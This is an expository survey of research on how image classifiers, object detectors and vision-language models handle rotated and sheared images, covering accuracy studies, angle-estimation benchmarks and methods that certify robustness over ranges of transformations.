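All the networks did worst when the object was 90° from upright, and better as it approached 180°. The study does not establish why, but one likely reason is that a quarter turn can point a long object straight at the camera or hide its most recognizable side, while a half turn often shows a familiar outline upside down.

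For object rotation, the experimenters turned the object in the picture plane and kept the background level. Most networks did only slightly better on this than on viewpoint rotation, even though the same side of the object stayed in view. Hidden surfaces therefore explain only a small part of these networks' difficulty with viewpoint rotation.

Rotating the whole image turned the background along with the object. The best networks did better this way than when the background stayed level, but most of the weaker ones did worse.

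Further tests suggest that the weaker networks use the background to help identify objects. Their accuracy fell when the background was rotated behind an upright object, whereas the best networks were unaffected. Replacing the natural backgrounds with grey also hurt most networks but helped the best ones when the object was in an unusual pose. Abbas and Deny conclude that the mismatch between a tilted object and a level scene makes recognition harder for the best networks. Results for image rotation therefore cannot be used in place of results for object rotation, because which of the two lowers accuracy more depends on the network.

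### What the training data changed

In Abbas and Deny's tests, the amount of training data mattered more than network design or training method. Networks trained on about a million ImageNet pictures did worst at recognizing objects in unusual poses, those trained on a larger ImageNet collection of 14 million did better, and those trained on hundreds of millions or billions did best. CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions, was an exception. It trained on 400 million pictures but did worse than other networks with very large training sets, perhaps because it had no further training on the ImageNet classes.

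The best network was Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network trained on 300 million images. It outperformed the SWAG networks, which were trained on 3.6 billion. Abbas and Deny suggest that augmentation may explain the difference. Noisy Student's training images included rotated and sheared copies, while SWAG's were only cropped and flipped.

The results by type of rotation fit that explanation. Noisy Student lost very little accuracy when the whole image was rotated, which its augmentation had included, but it still made errors when only the object turned or when the viewpoint changed. Rotating a training photograph doesn't tilt a truck relative to the road or show its underside.

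Augmentation cannot explain all of the gain, though, because a smaller EfficientNet trained by the same method on the same pictures did no better than many networks with far less training data. The networks also differed in several ways at once, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of more pictures, more parameters and rotated copies.

Losses also build up when an object is unusual in more than one way. Turning it about all three axes at once lowered accuracy by a further 6% to 16.5%. When the experimenters also shrank the object, the accuracy of most networks was close to what multiplication predicts:

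$$P(\text{correct when turned and shrunk}) \approx P(\text{correct when turned}) \times P(\text{correct when shrunk})$$

A network that is right on 80% of rotated objects and 90% of small objects would then be right on about 72% of objects that are both rotated and small.

Losses were much smaller on real photographs. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 frames from videos filmed by people walking around everyday objects such as benches and microwaves. Accuracy was on average only 5.2% lower than on ordinary photographs of the same classes, and four networks with very large training sets lost almost no accuracy. Walking around a bench shows its back and sides, but the bench stays upright. The large losses therefore occur in poses that are rare in everyday photographs, although a car's camera could still film an overturned lorry.

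### People and viewing time

People also take longer to recognize things that are not upright. Ollikka and colleagues cite a 1985 experiment by the psychologist Pierre Jolicoeur, in which the time people took to name a drawing grew in proportion to its angle from upright. A standard image classifier does the same amount of computation for every picture, so it cannot spend longer on a difficult one.

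The 2024 comparison limited how long people could look. Its 147 pictures showed 51 objects without backgrounds, either upright or in unusual poses, nearly all of which involved viewpoint rotation. Twenty-four people and five classifiers chose between two labels for each picture, so guessing would score 50%. In the timed trials, a burst of visual noise followed each picture to interrupt further processing.

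| | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

With unlimited time, people answered after 2 seconds on average and the unusual pose cost them nothing. At 40 milliseconds, they scored about the same as the classifiers. Brief viewing did much less harm to their recognition of upright objects, so the extra time helps specifically with unusual poses. (People saw each picture in a timed trial before they saw it without a limit, which may have helped a little.)

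The choice of pictures was somewhat unfair to the classifiers. Of the 96 unusual poses, 45 were chosen because Noisy Student EfficientNet had failed on them, and other networks tend to fail on the same pictures. On the 51 poses that Noisy Student had classified correctly, the five classifiers averaged 80% accuracy, while people were right nearly every time.

Hurried people and classifiers scored equally, but the classifiers tended to fail on the same pictures as each other and not on those that people got wrong at 40 milliseconds. All the classifiers mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs resemble matches, while most people recognized it from its overall structure. People had more trouble with a jellyfish, whose outline could also be a lampshade's, but the classifiers could use the fine pattern on its body. Ollikka and colleagues suggest from such examples that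 people rely more on structure and classifiers more on detail, but they did not vary the two separately.

The study also tested vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and answer in words. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7% on the unusual poses and Gemini 1.5 Pro 96.6%, close to people with unlimited time. The other models ranged from 46% to 85%. So a 2024 model could handle large viewpoint rotations, at least when choosing between two labels. It is unclear why Gemini did so well. Seeing both labels may help a model interpret the picture, but the other vision-language models saw both labels too, so differences in training data are another possibility.

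### Recognizing an object and naming its angle

A model can recognize a rotated dog without being able to estimate how far it has turned. A perfectly invariant output, for instance, contains no information about the rotation. A model might also detect from the horizon that a photograph is upside down and still fail to identify the animal in it. Recent tests of vision-language models mostly measure whether they can identify the angle, so the results provide little evidence of how well these models recognize rotated objects.

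Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*, asked models to identify image rotation. They showed one photograph at a time, turned counter-clockwise by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°, and asked which of the four angles applied. They had removed photographs that look much the same whichever way up they are. The scores on the 50-picture set that people also took were:

| Correct angle | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
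|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |

The models nearly always identify upright photographs and usually identify upside-down ones. Their scores at 90° and 270° average between 43% and 50%, about what a model would get if it could detect that a picture was on its side but chose the direction at random. GPT-4o's errors fit this pattern, since it mostly confused the two sideways positions with each other. When Niu and colleagues asked it only whether a sideways picture had turned clockwise or counter-clockwise, it answered "counter-clockwise" most of the time, regardless of the correct answer.

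Extra training on rotated versions of 1,000 photographs raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on upside-down pictures from almost zero to about 80%. It did not fix the confusion between 90° and 270°, where every gain in accuracy on one rotation came with a loss on the other.

A voting procedure worked better for GPT-4o. It rotates the picture by a further 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, has the model estimate the angle each time, and subtracts the added rotation to get four votes on the original angle. Two of the four versions must be upright or upside down, where the model is usually right, so two votes normally agree on the correct angle. If the model always answers 90° for sideways pictures, a third vote is also correct. Voting raised GPT-4o's accuracy at 270° from 21% to 86%, but it takes four queries per picture and relies on knowing that the original angle is a multiple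 of 90°.

### Photographs, sketches and unfamiliar letters

In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) first tested encoders, the parts of vision-language models that turn a picture into features. They ran three widely used encoders (CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP) and the one in Qwen2.5-VL-7B on printed and handwritten characters. Each encoder summarized the whole picture as one list of numbers. The researchers compared the lists for the upright and rotated versions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction.

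Similarity stayed high for rotations up to about 30° and then fell. DINOv2's features changed the most, while SigLIP's and Qwen's stayed more alike at large angles. The study concludes that Qwen's encoder appears to keep its invariance and that the language part of the model then loses it. High similarity is weak evidence for this, because two different black letters on a white background may also produce similar features, and an encoder that gave every picture the same features would score a perfect 1 at every angle.

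The next test showed whole vision-language models two pictures and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. Half the pairs were true rotations, and the other half used a different object or character. The table gives the share of true rotations that the models accepted:

| True rotations accepted | Photographs | Sketches | Characters from 50 scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0% | 84.8% | 70.2% |
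| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.3% | 73.2% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 55.3% | 14.5% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29.2% | 5.7% | 13.5% |

All four models did better on photographs than on sketches. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models identify the object in both pictures and use that as a shortcut, which works less well when a sketch contains little they can identify. Photographs and sketches can be compared fairly because both were rotated by 90°, 180° and 270°. The characters were rotated by 10° to 90°, so their results are not strictly comparable with the other two.

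Familiarity explains only part of the results. Gemini accepted a larger share of true rotations for printed English letters (78.6%) than for the 50 scripts, as expected from the shortcut, but GPT-5.2 accepted a smaller share (53.4%).

Some of the failures also reflect a bias toward answering "no". On the characters from 50 scripts, the Qwen models rejected at least 86% of the true rotations and at least 94% of the false pairs. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5.2 accepted 85% of the true rotations of Malayalam characters, up from 34%, while its correct rejections of false pairs fell only from 94% to 91%. It could evidently recognize more of the rotations than its answers without the examples suggested. For Qwen3-VL-30B, the same examples raised acceptance of true rotations from 2% to 72%, but it also began to accept about a fifth of the false pairs.

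The models were much better at identifying the objects in the pictures. All six models in the study chose the correct kind of object from seven options at least 94% of the time, even on sketches. This does not prove that they can recognize rotated objects, because each question also included the upright picture, and a model could have answered from that alone.

In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on 68 images that people interpret differently after a half turn, such as drawings that contain a second figure when upside down. When the pictures were shown separately, the models identified 56% to 75% of the originals and 41% to 59% of the rotated versions. When they saw only the original and had to predict what the rotated version would show, they scored 9% to 26%. In a test with strings of characters, several models could read more than 90%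 of the strings in both the original and the rotated pictures, but no model predicted more than about 6% of the rotated strings from the originals.

The experiment behind that last contrast used characters that rotate into other valid characters, as a 6 turns into a 9, so the rotated pictures contained ordinary upright text and did not test whether the models could read upside-down writing. The models still had difficulty predicting the result when they received the strings as plain text, so at least part of the problem is working out the effect of a rotation rather than seeing it.

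### Angles of viewpoint rotation

The same gap between noticing a change and measuring it appears with viewpoint rotation. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, photographed no new objects but used existing turntable pictures of 73 products, taken every 5°. They showed 12 vision-language models two views of the same product and asked about the turn between them. (The study's own term for this is object rotation.)

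| | GPT-5.4 | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 97.9% | 100% | – |
| Is the turn small, medium or large? | 53.1% | 88.9% | 33.3% |
| Which of nine angles is it? | 34.6% | 56.5% | 11.1% |

GPT-5.4, the newest model in any of these studies, could nearly always detect that an object had been rotated but was only moderately better than chance at judging how far. People also found the exact angle hard to judge, but their wrong answers were usually close, such as 45° for 30°. At least 92% of the answers from three open models were 0°, 90° or 180°, although these were only three of the nine possible angles. The models favoured the same three angles even when they received no pictures, so the preference seems to come largely from the text they were trained on.

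The features inside these models contained more information about the angle than their answers did. The experimenters trained a simple linear classifier to predict the size of the rotation from the same internal state that produces the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the classifier beat the models' answers by 17 to 19 points at telling small, medium and large rotations apart. For exact angles, the two scored almost the same, which suggests that the precise angle is hard to recover from the features.

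The researchers then built a small decoder that estimates the rotation from the model's visual features and adds it to the prompt as text. This raised the average score of three open models over the benchmark's eight tasks by 8 to 13 points, without changing the models. Some of the failures to name an angle therefore come from how a model uses its features, so a poor answer about the angle does not by itself show that the features lack information about the rotation.

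## Shear, and guarantees over ranges of transformations

Shear changes an object's proportions and the angles between its parts, so a shear test can reveal that a classifier relies on either. A rotation test cannot, because rotation preserves both. A shear with factor k includes a rotation by arctan(k/2), so the fairest test compares the shear with that rotation alone.

### Which views a shear imitates

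A distant flat object, such as a road sign, looks squeezed in one direction when it tilts away from the camera. A tilt by an angle α multiplies its extent in that direction by cos α and leaves the other direction alone. A shear squeezes one direction and stretches the other. Apart from the object's size and its orientation in the picture, the two produce the same shape when

$$\cos\alpha = \left(\sqrt{1 + k^2/4} - k/2\right)^2 .$$

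A shear with k = 0.3 (16.7°) matches a tilt of about 42°, and even k = 0.02 (1.1°) matches a tilt of 11°. These matches require the sign to tilt about an axis that runs roughly along one of its diagonals. A sign that turns about its vertical axis becomes narrower but does not slant.

A camera that moves sideways over flat ground also produces a shear. If a level camera at height h moves sideways by t, a point on the ground v pixels below the horizon shifts by (t/h)·v pixels, so the image of the ground shears with k = t/h. For a camera 1.5 metres above a road, a sideways movement of 15 centimetres gives k = 0.1, or a shear angle of 5.7°.

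Neither imitation works for objects with depth. For example, the head and feet of a person standing on that road are the same distance from the camera, so both shift equally and the person stays upright in the picture, whereas a shear would make the person slant.

Even for flat objects the match breaks down at close range, where the nearer edge of a sign looks longer than the farther one. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, describe such views with a homography, the general mapping between two photographs of one flat surface:

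$$x' = \frac{ax + by + c}{px + qy + 1}, \qquad y' = \frac{dx + ey + f}{px + qy + 1}$$

Rotation, shear, scaling and shifting are the special case where p = q = 0, and they keep parallel lines parallel. When p or q is not zero, parallel lines can converge, as the edges of a road do in a photograph.

### Measurements of classifiers under shear

There is much less evidence on shear than on rotation, partly because broad tests of classifiers often leave shear out. Wang and colleagues' comparison of 18 ImageNet classifiers covered rotation, shifts and scaling. Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf (2018), in *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested the same three and several changes of colour, blur and noise. Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, used 12 alterations, including rotation but not shear.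 *Geometric robustness of deep networks* searches over homographies, which include shear, but Durand and colleagues note that its score is hard to compare with other measures of robustness.

One direct measurement comes from a study of tampering. Mekala, Magnusson and colleagues (2019), in *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations*, trained a ResNet-34 to recognise 15 classes useful at sea, such as lighthouses and submarines. They then took 1,000 clean photographs and made an adversarial copy of each by adding faint noise designed to cause an error. For every picture, they measured how far a small transformation moved the network's confidence in its original answer:

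| Average change in confidence | Clean | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Shear of 1° (k = 0.017) | 1.4 points | 31.9 points |
| Rotation of 0.5° | 0.5 points | 32.9 points |

The network's predictions on clean pictures were very steady under the shear. For half the pictures, they changed by less than a quarter of a point, although for one they changed by 27 points. Adversarial noise depends on the exact position of each pixel, so even a slight displacement disrupts it.

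A 1° shear includes a rotation of almost exactly 0.5°, so the clean column comes close to the fair comparison described above. Shear changed confidence about three times as much as rotation did, perhaps because it also changes the picture's proportions. The software may also have contributed, since a program that holds the top edge in place instead of the centre line also shifts the middle of a 224-pixel picture by about 2 pixels. Both changes in confidence were small, and the study measured confidence in the original answer, not accuracy.

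Mekala and colleagues used the contrast to build a tampering detector. It applies 60 shears, from 1° to about 54°, and flags a picture if any of them changes the confidence by an unusually large amount. On 2,000 new pictures, it flagged 90% of the adversarial ones and none of the clean ones, while the rotation-based version flagged 79% and 3%, respectively. The lack of false alarms is surprising because each clean picture had 60 chances to be flagged. At 1°, the threshold was about 5.6 points, and at least one of the original clean pictures far exceeded it. At larger shears, the confidence on clean pictures also began to vary about as much as on adversarial ones.

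*Tilt your Head* (Schmidt and Stober, 2024) presents a way to handle rotation, scaling and shear without retraining the classifier. The program tries many transformations that might restore a picture to its usual form, runs the classifier on each result and looks for a sharp peak in confidence compared with neighbouring transformations. It doesn't simply choose the highest confidence, because that can be misleading. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, confidence rose again when the clothes lay on their side, because that position strongly activated the network's detectors of horizontal edges. The method beat the alternatives in all the study's tests on transformations absent from training, but every prediction requires many runs of the classifier.

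Studies of shear use very different ranges. The last column below gives the sideways movement of the top edge as a share of the picture's height, which is k/2:

| Use of shear | Angle | k | Movement of top edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training range in *AutoAugment* | ±16.7° | ±0.3 | 15% |
| Smallest shear in Mekala and colleagues | 1° | 0.017 | 0.9% |
| Largest shear in Mekala and colleagues | 54.1° | 1.38 | 69% |
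| Usual range in the proofs described below | ±1.1° | ±0.02 | 1% |

A result at 1° is therefore weak evidence about the shears that developers commonly use in training, which can be more than 15 times as strong.

### How a proof covers a whole range

Certification, unlike a grid search, proves that the prediction stays the same throughout a continuous range of transformations. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly and for which this proof succeeds. The true worst-case accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the worst-case accuracy found by a grid search.

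The simplest method to follow is the one in Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*. It first finds the lowest and highest value that each pixel could take. Consider every shear factor from 0 to 0.02 and a pixel 10 rows above the centre line. The source of this pixel lies between 0 and 0.2 pixels to the left of its own position. Suppose the original picture has a brightness of 0.8 at that position and 0.3 one pixel further left, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Bilinear interpolation gives the first value a weight between 0.8 and 1 and the second a weight between 0 and 0.2. Combining the extremes gives the bounds

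$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 0.3 = 0.64 \quad\text{and}\quad 1 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.86 .$$

The actual brightness only varies from 0.70 to 0.80, because the two weights always add up to 1. The calculation doesn't account for this, so its interval is too wide, but it still contains every value that can occur.

The second step passes these intervals through the network. A layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds constants b. If its inputs lie between z₁ and z₂, its outputs lie between μ − r and μ + r, where

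$$\mu = W\,\frac{z_1 + z_2}{2} + b, \qquad r = |W|\,\frac{z_2 - z_1}{2}$$

and |W| contains the weights without their minus signs. Most layers then replace negative values with zero, which the program does to both ends of each interval. After the last layer, every class has a lowest and a highest possible score. If the lowest score of the correct class is above the highest score of every other class, no shear in the range can change the prediction.

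If the intervals overlap, the proof fails, but the classifier may still be right at every shear. The intervals let each pixel vary independently, so they also cover images in which one row has sheared by 0.02 and the next has not sheared at all. Each layer of the network can make the intervals even wider than they need to be.

The remedy is to split the range and prove the guarantee for each piece separately. In the example, shears from 0 to 0.01 give an interval of 0.72 to 0.83, and shears from 0.01 to 0.02 give 0.67 to 0.78, each half as wide as before. Some proofs need far more pieces. To cover rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10, the method used 100,000 pieces of 0.0002° for each picture.

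### Sloping bounds

DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the fixed limits with sloping lines. In the example, the pixel's brightness is 0.8 − 5k, so a line describes it exactly. The lines for all the pixels depend on the same k, which preserves some of the connection between the pixels.

For most pixels, brightness follows a curve, and a program has to find one line that stays below it and another that stays above. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, set out how DeepG finds the lower line:

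1. It computes the pixel's brightness at sample points in the range and fits the closest line that lies on or below all of them. Between the samples, the curve may still dip under this line.
2. It calculates a limit L on how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change.
3. It divides the range into short stretches of width w and measures the gap in the middle of each. Within a stretch, the gap cannot fall by more than L·w/2 from that value, so lowering the line by the largest possible shortfall makes it valid everywhere.

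The upper line works the same way. The calculation is slow because the program must solve an optimisation problem for every pixel. Certifying one CIFAR-10 picture for rotations of up to 10° took about 40 minutes on Cohen and colleagues' processor. Their version, Super-DeepG, replaces the optimisation with direct formulas that a graphics processor can apply to all pixels at once. It certified the same share of pictures, taking 7.6 seconds for each.

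### Certified accuracy for rotation and shear

Cohen and colleagues certified 100 pictures from each dataset. Their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks have four or five layers, and their network for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, comes from a verification competition. Yang and colleagues certified 10,000 pictures from each dataset, using networks trained to make the proofs easier.

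| Study and dataset | Range | Untouched | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen, MNIST | rotation ±30° | 98% | 98% |
| Cohen, MNIST | shear ±0.02 (±1.1°) | 100% | 100% |
| Cohen, CIFAR-10 | rotation ±10° | 74% | 65% |
| Cohen, CIFAR-10 | shear ±0.02 | 72% | 69% |
| Cohen, Tiny ImageNet | rotation ±5° | 59% | 18% |
| Cohen, Tiny ImageNet | shear ±0.02 | 59% | 48% |
| Yang, MNIST | rotation ±30° | 99.1% | 94.2% |
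| Yang, CIFAR-10 | rotation ±10° | 80.5% | 63.2% |
| Yang, CIFAR-10 | rotation ±2° with shear ±0.02 | 70.1% | 51.0% |
| Yang, Tiny ImageNet (Wide ResNet) | rotation ±5° | 32.2% | 17.4% |
| Yang, Tiny ImageNet (Wide ResNet) | shear ±0.02 | 35.5% | 25.7% |

The certified figures are higher for shear than for rotation, but the shears are far smaller. On pictures of these sizes, a shear of 0.02 moves pixels by at most about 0.6 of a pixel, while the largest rotations move the corners by 3 to 10 pixels. The table is therefore not evidence that classifiers tolerate shear better than rotation.

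Certified accuracy also depends heavily on the method of proof, so a low figure may mean only that the bounds are loose. For one MNIST network and rotations of up to 30°, Cohen and colleagues certified 86% of the pictures when splitting the range into 6° pieces and 98% with 1° pieces. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) bounds each pixel's value with bent lines, which follow its curve more closely as the angle changes, and certified 91% with 6° pieces. The differences are larger on CIFAR-10. For one network and rotations of up to 10°, the interval method never certified more than 23%, however small the pieces, while Super-DeepG certified 65%.

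### Training for provable robustness

Yang and colleagues improved the interval method's results by including the bounds in training. For each training picture, their program draws a random transformation and computes the intervals for a short range around it. The training loss combines the ordinary loss with the loss for the worst scores that the intervals allow, which pushes the network towards weights that keep the intervals narrow.

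They also applied this to a network that estimates a steering angle from a road photograph, with the photograph rotated by up to 2°. After ordinary training with rotated copies, the network's average error was 6.1°, but the bounds were useless because they allowed any steering angle from −90° to 90°. Training with the bounds lowered the average error to 5.4°, and the bounds then guaranteed an average worst-case error of at most 8.1°.

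The effect on accuracy varies with the task. On Tiny ImageNet, Yang and colleagues' seven-layer network classified 27% of the untouched pictures correctly, and the method certified 19% for shear. The competition network, which had no special training for geometric changes, classified 59% correctly, and Super-DeepG certified 48%. The gap is too large to result from the different numbers of pictures in the two tests. More precise bounds can thus reduce the need to train a network specifically for certification.

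### Proofs for camera movement

Durand and colleagues extended the method with sloping bounds to homographies, and tested 100 pictures from each dataset. The rows below show the share of pictures with a proof that the correct prediction does not change:

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0° to 5° (rotation of the picture) | 61% | 69% |
| Sideways movement, 0 to 1 m (shear) | 73% | 83% |
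| Pitch, 0° to 5° (tilting up or down) | 5% | 10% |
| Yaw, 0° to 5° (turning left or right) | 25% | 7% |

Durand and colleagues suggest that the networks do better under roll and sideways movement than under pitch and yaw because training often includes rotated and sheared copies of pictures. But pitch and yaw shift the whole picture as well as changing its perspective. With the focal lengths in the experiment, a yaw of 5° moves the centre by roughly 13% of the picture's width. The low figures for pitch and yaw may be due more to this shift than to converging lines. For a set of German traffic signs, the method certified no pictures under any of the movements, but many of the proof attempts ran out of time.

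The share of images with a guarantee also falls quickly as the range grows. On MNIST, it fell from 76% for a yaw of up to 1° to 25% for up to 5° and zero for up to 10°. In a more practical test of a network that decides whether a runway is visible, the answer was guaranteed for only 1% of the pictures when the camera could rotate by 1°.

### Methods for larger models

These proofs are harder for large pictures and deep networks, because the program must bound more pixels and slack in the bounds can build up through more layers. When it does, the range of transformations must be split into smaller pieces. On the competition network for Tiny ImageNet, the interval method ran out of memory before it could certify much more than 10% of the pictures for rotations of up to 5°. Combining transformations also takes more computation, because splitting rotation and shear into 100 pieces each gives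 10,000 combinations. The methods with the tightest bounds also rely on exact solvers, which Durand and colleagues describe as limited to small networks.

GeoRobust, the search program by Wang and colleagues, uses only the network's outputs, so it doesn't need to bound pixels or layers. If the correct class leads by 0.4 at some angle, and this lead cannot change by more than 0.1 per degree, then the prediction cannot change within 4° in either direction. A few such tests can cover the whole range. However, the guarantee is wrong if the true limit is higher than 0.1 per degree, and this limit is hard to establish for a large network.

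*Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) takes a similar approach with a program called H²V. The program runs a single curve through all combinations of the transformations, so that it only has to search along that curve, and it keeps refining its estimate of how fast the network's output can change. It works on ImageNet networks as large as ResNet-152 and on vision transformers. Its results are proofs only under certain conditions, although the researchers found no incorrect results in a large set of benchmarks.

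Randomised smoothing is another route to large models, and it changes the classifier itself. Like the voting defence that Engstrom and colleagues tested, it returns the most common answer over many randomly transformed copies of the picture, but the random angles follow a bell curve, which makes a guarantee possible. Rotating the picture a little only moves the centre of the bell curve, so most of the possible copies remain about as likely as before, and a clear majority cannot suddenly disappear. If the curve has standard deviation σ and the winning class has a probability p above one half, the answer is safe for every rotation smaller than

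$$\sigma \cdot \Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 10° and p = 0.9, this gives 12.8°. The same reasoning applies to horizontal shear, because two shears in a row add up to one, just as two rotations do. On real pixels, the guarantee must also allow for interpolation, since rotating a picture twice does not give exactly the same pixels as rotating it once by the total angle.

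The method works with any network because it uses only the network's outputs. However, a program can only estimate p from a sample of copies, so the guarantee always has some chance of being false. The guarantee also covers only the voting procedure, not the original network. Yang and colleagues note that each prediction can take up to 10,000 runs of the network.

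## What rotation does to detections

A detector can miss an object, give it the wrong label, place its box badly, or report an object where there is none (a false alarm), while a classifier can only give a wrong label. Most tests of detectors under rotation report only average precision (AP), which combines all four kinds of mistake into one score and hides some of them.

Evaluators compute AP one class at a time, so it does not show wrong labels as a separate error. A dog with a well-placed box and the label "cat" counts as a missed dog and a false detection of a cat. The score would be the same if the detector had missed the dog and reported a cat on an empty patch of grass. A badly placed box does not lower AP until its IoU drops below the threshold, when it also counts as a miss and a false detection.

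Many false alarms also have no effect on AP. After the detector's last correct box, any number of false boxes with lower confidence leave the score unchanged. Borji (2020), in *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors*, cut single objects out of COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs for testing detectors, and put each on a white background. For 36,781 objects, the detector FCOS returned about 1.3 million boxes, six times as many as the roughly 209,000 from Faster R-CNN, yet it scored a higher AP (34.5 versus 31.1).

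AP also depends on the order of the confidence values, not on their size. Suppose a detector finds three objects with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and rotation halves every value. The AP stays the same, but a program that ignores boxes below 0.25 now loses the third object.

### Upside-down pictures

Borji also flipped the COCO pictures top to bottom, which is the same as rotating them by 180° and then mirroring them left to right. Spieker and Gotlieb (2019), in *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits*, found that left-right mirroring was among the changes that harmed a detector least, so the effect of a top-to-bottom flip should be close to that of a 180° rotation. The flip needs no interpolation, leaves no empty corners, and keeps every box as tight as before.

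| Detector | AP upright | AP flipped | AP50 upright | AP50 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 36.4 | 15.5 | 58.4 | 27.3 |
| RetinaNet | 40.0 | 18.7 | 60.9 | 30.7 |
| FCOS | 42.8 | 19.1 | 62.6 | 30.2 |
| SSD512 | 29.3 | 12.1 | 49.2 | 22.2 |

All four detectors lost more than half of their AP. AP50, which counts loosely placed boxes as correct, also fell by about half, so slightly misplaced boxes cannot be the main problem.

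The losses vary by class much as Alsallakh and colleagues found for classifiers. Borji doesn't report upright scores by class for the full pictures, but does for pictures with the background removed, on which FCOS's overall AP is about the same (43.6 against 42.8).

| AP of FCOS | Upright, no background | Flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Frisbee | 58.1 | 51.1 |
| Pizza | 55.4 | 43.8 |
| Fork | 33.2 | 24.2 |
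| Giraffe | 72.2 | 39.5 |
| Elephant | 66.0 | 16.1 |
| Car | 43.0 | 3.5 |

Rotation only slightly reduces detections of round objects and objects that people photograph from all sides, such as forks on a table, but it eliminates almost all detections of cars. It affects giraffes less than elephants, perhaps because giraffes have distinctive coats.

To find out which errors cost the most, Borji corrected them one type at a time and recorded how far the score rose. The procedure first deletes boxes that barely touch any object of their class, then moves badly placed boxes onto their objects, deletes duplicates and finally adds the missed objects. FCOS is the only detector with results for both upright and flipped COCO pictures:

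| Points of AP50 gained by FCOS | Upright | Flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting boxes with no matching object | 7.0 | 11.1 |
| Moving badly placed boxes | 11.2 | 15.8 |
| Deleting duplicates | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| Adding missed objects | 14.6 | 34.4 |

(Borji's own table for upright pictures starts from the AP averaged over ten thresholds, which makes the first correction look much larger. The figures here start from AP50 in both columns.)

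Every type of error lowers accuracy more after rotation, missed objects most of all. But the procedure treats each class separately, so an upside-down dog that the detector labels "cat" counts in both the first row and the last. Some of the increase in missed objects may therefore come from wrong labels.

### Pictures at every angle

Shibata, Tanaka and Okutomi (2022), in *Robustizing Object Detection Networks Using Augmented Feature Pooling*, tested image rotation through the full 360 degrees. They built COCO-Rot by rotating COCO's 118,000 training images and 5,000 validation images to arbitrary angles. COCO includes an outline of every object, so they could rotate the outline and draw a new, tight box around it. An upright box drawn around the rotated original box would have been too large, a problem the next section covers.

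Shibata and colleagues' main detector was Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then labels them and adjusts their boxes. After training on upright pictures, it scored an AP of 15.8 on COCO-Rot, while Borji's Faster R-CNN, from the same software library, scored 36.4 on upright COCO pictures. When Shibata and colleagues retrained only the head on rotated pictures and left the backbone unchanged, their score rose to 24.6. The backbone's features must therefore contain useful information about rotated objects that the original head could not use.

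The features themselves still change with rotation. If the backbone were equivariant, turning the features of a rotated picture back would recover those of the original. Shibata and colleagues tested this by rotating a picture, computing its features, turning those back and passing them to the head. This returned the objects to their original positions, so the head did not have to draw boxes around tilted objects. Accuracy still fell sharply with both a convolutional backbone (ResNet-50) and a transformer (Swin). For most angles, interpolation and cut-off corners must contribute to the drop, but the result indicates that much of the damage occurs before the detector places any boxes.

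Their remedy is to pool features over many angles. The program makes 16 copies of the picture, one every 22.5°, runs the backbone on each and turns the 16 sets of features back into line. It then keeps the largest value at each position. With F for the backbone and R for a rotation by the angle in its subscript, the result is

$$\hat{x} = \max_{\theta}\; R_{-\theta}\,F(R_{\theta}x)$$

Rotating the original picture by 22.5° only changes the order of the 16 copies the program makes. Apart from the effects of interpolation and lost corners, the pooled features therefore turn by 22.5° too, which makes them equivariant to those 16 rotations. This requires running the backbone 16 times for every picture.

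The table compares this with a simpler method that runs the whole detector on four copies of the picture, each rotated 90 degrees from the last, and merges the boxes.

| AP of Faster R-CNN on COCO-Rot | Head trained on upright pictures | Head trained on rotated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 15.8 | 24.6 |
| Merging boxes from 4 copies | 24.7 | 27.6 |
| Pooling features from 16 copies | 21.3 | 30.0 |
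| Both | 26.3 | 30.0 |

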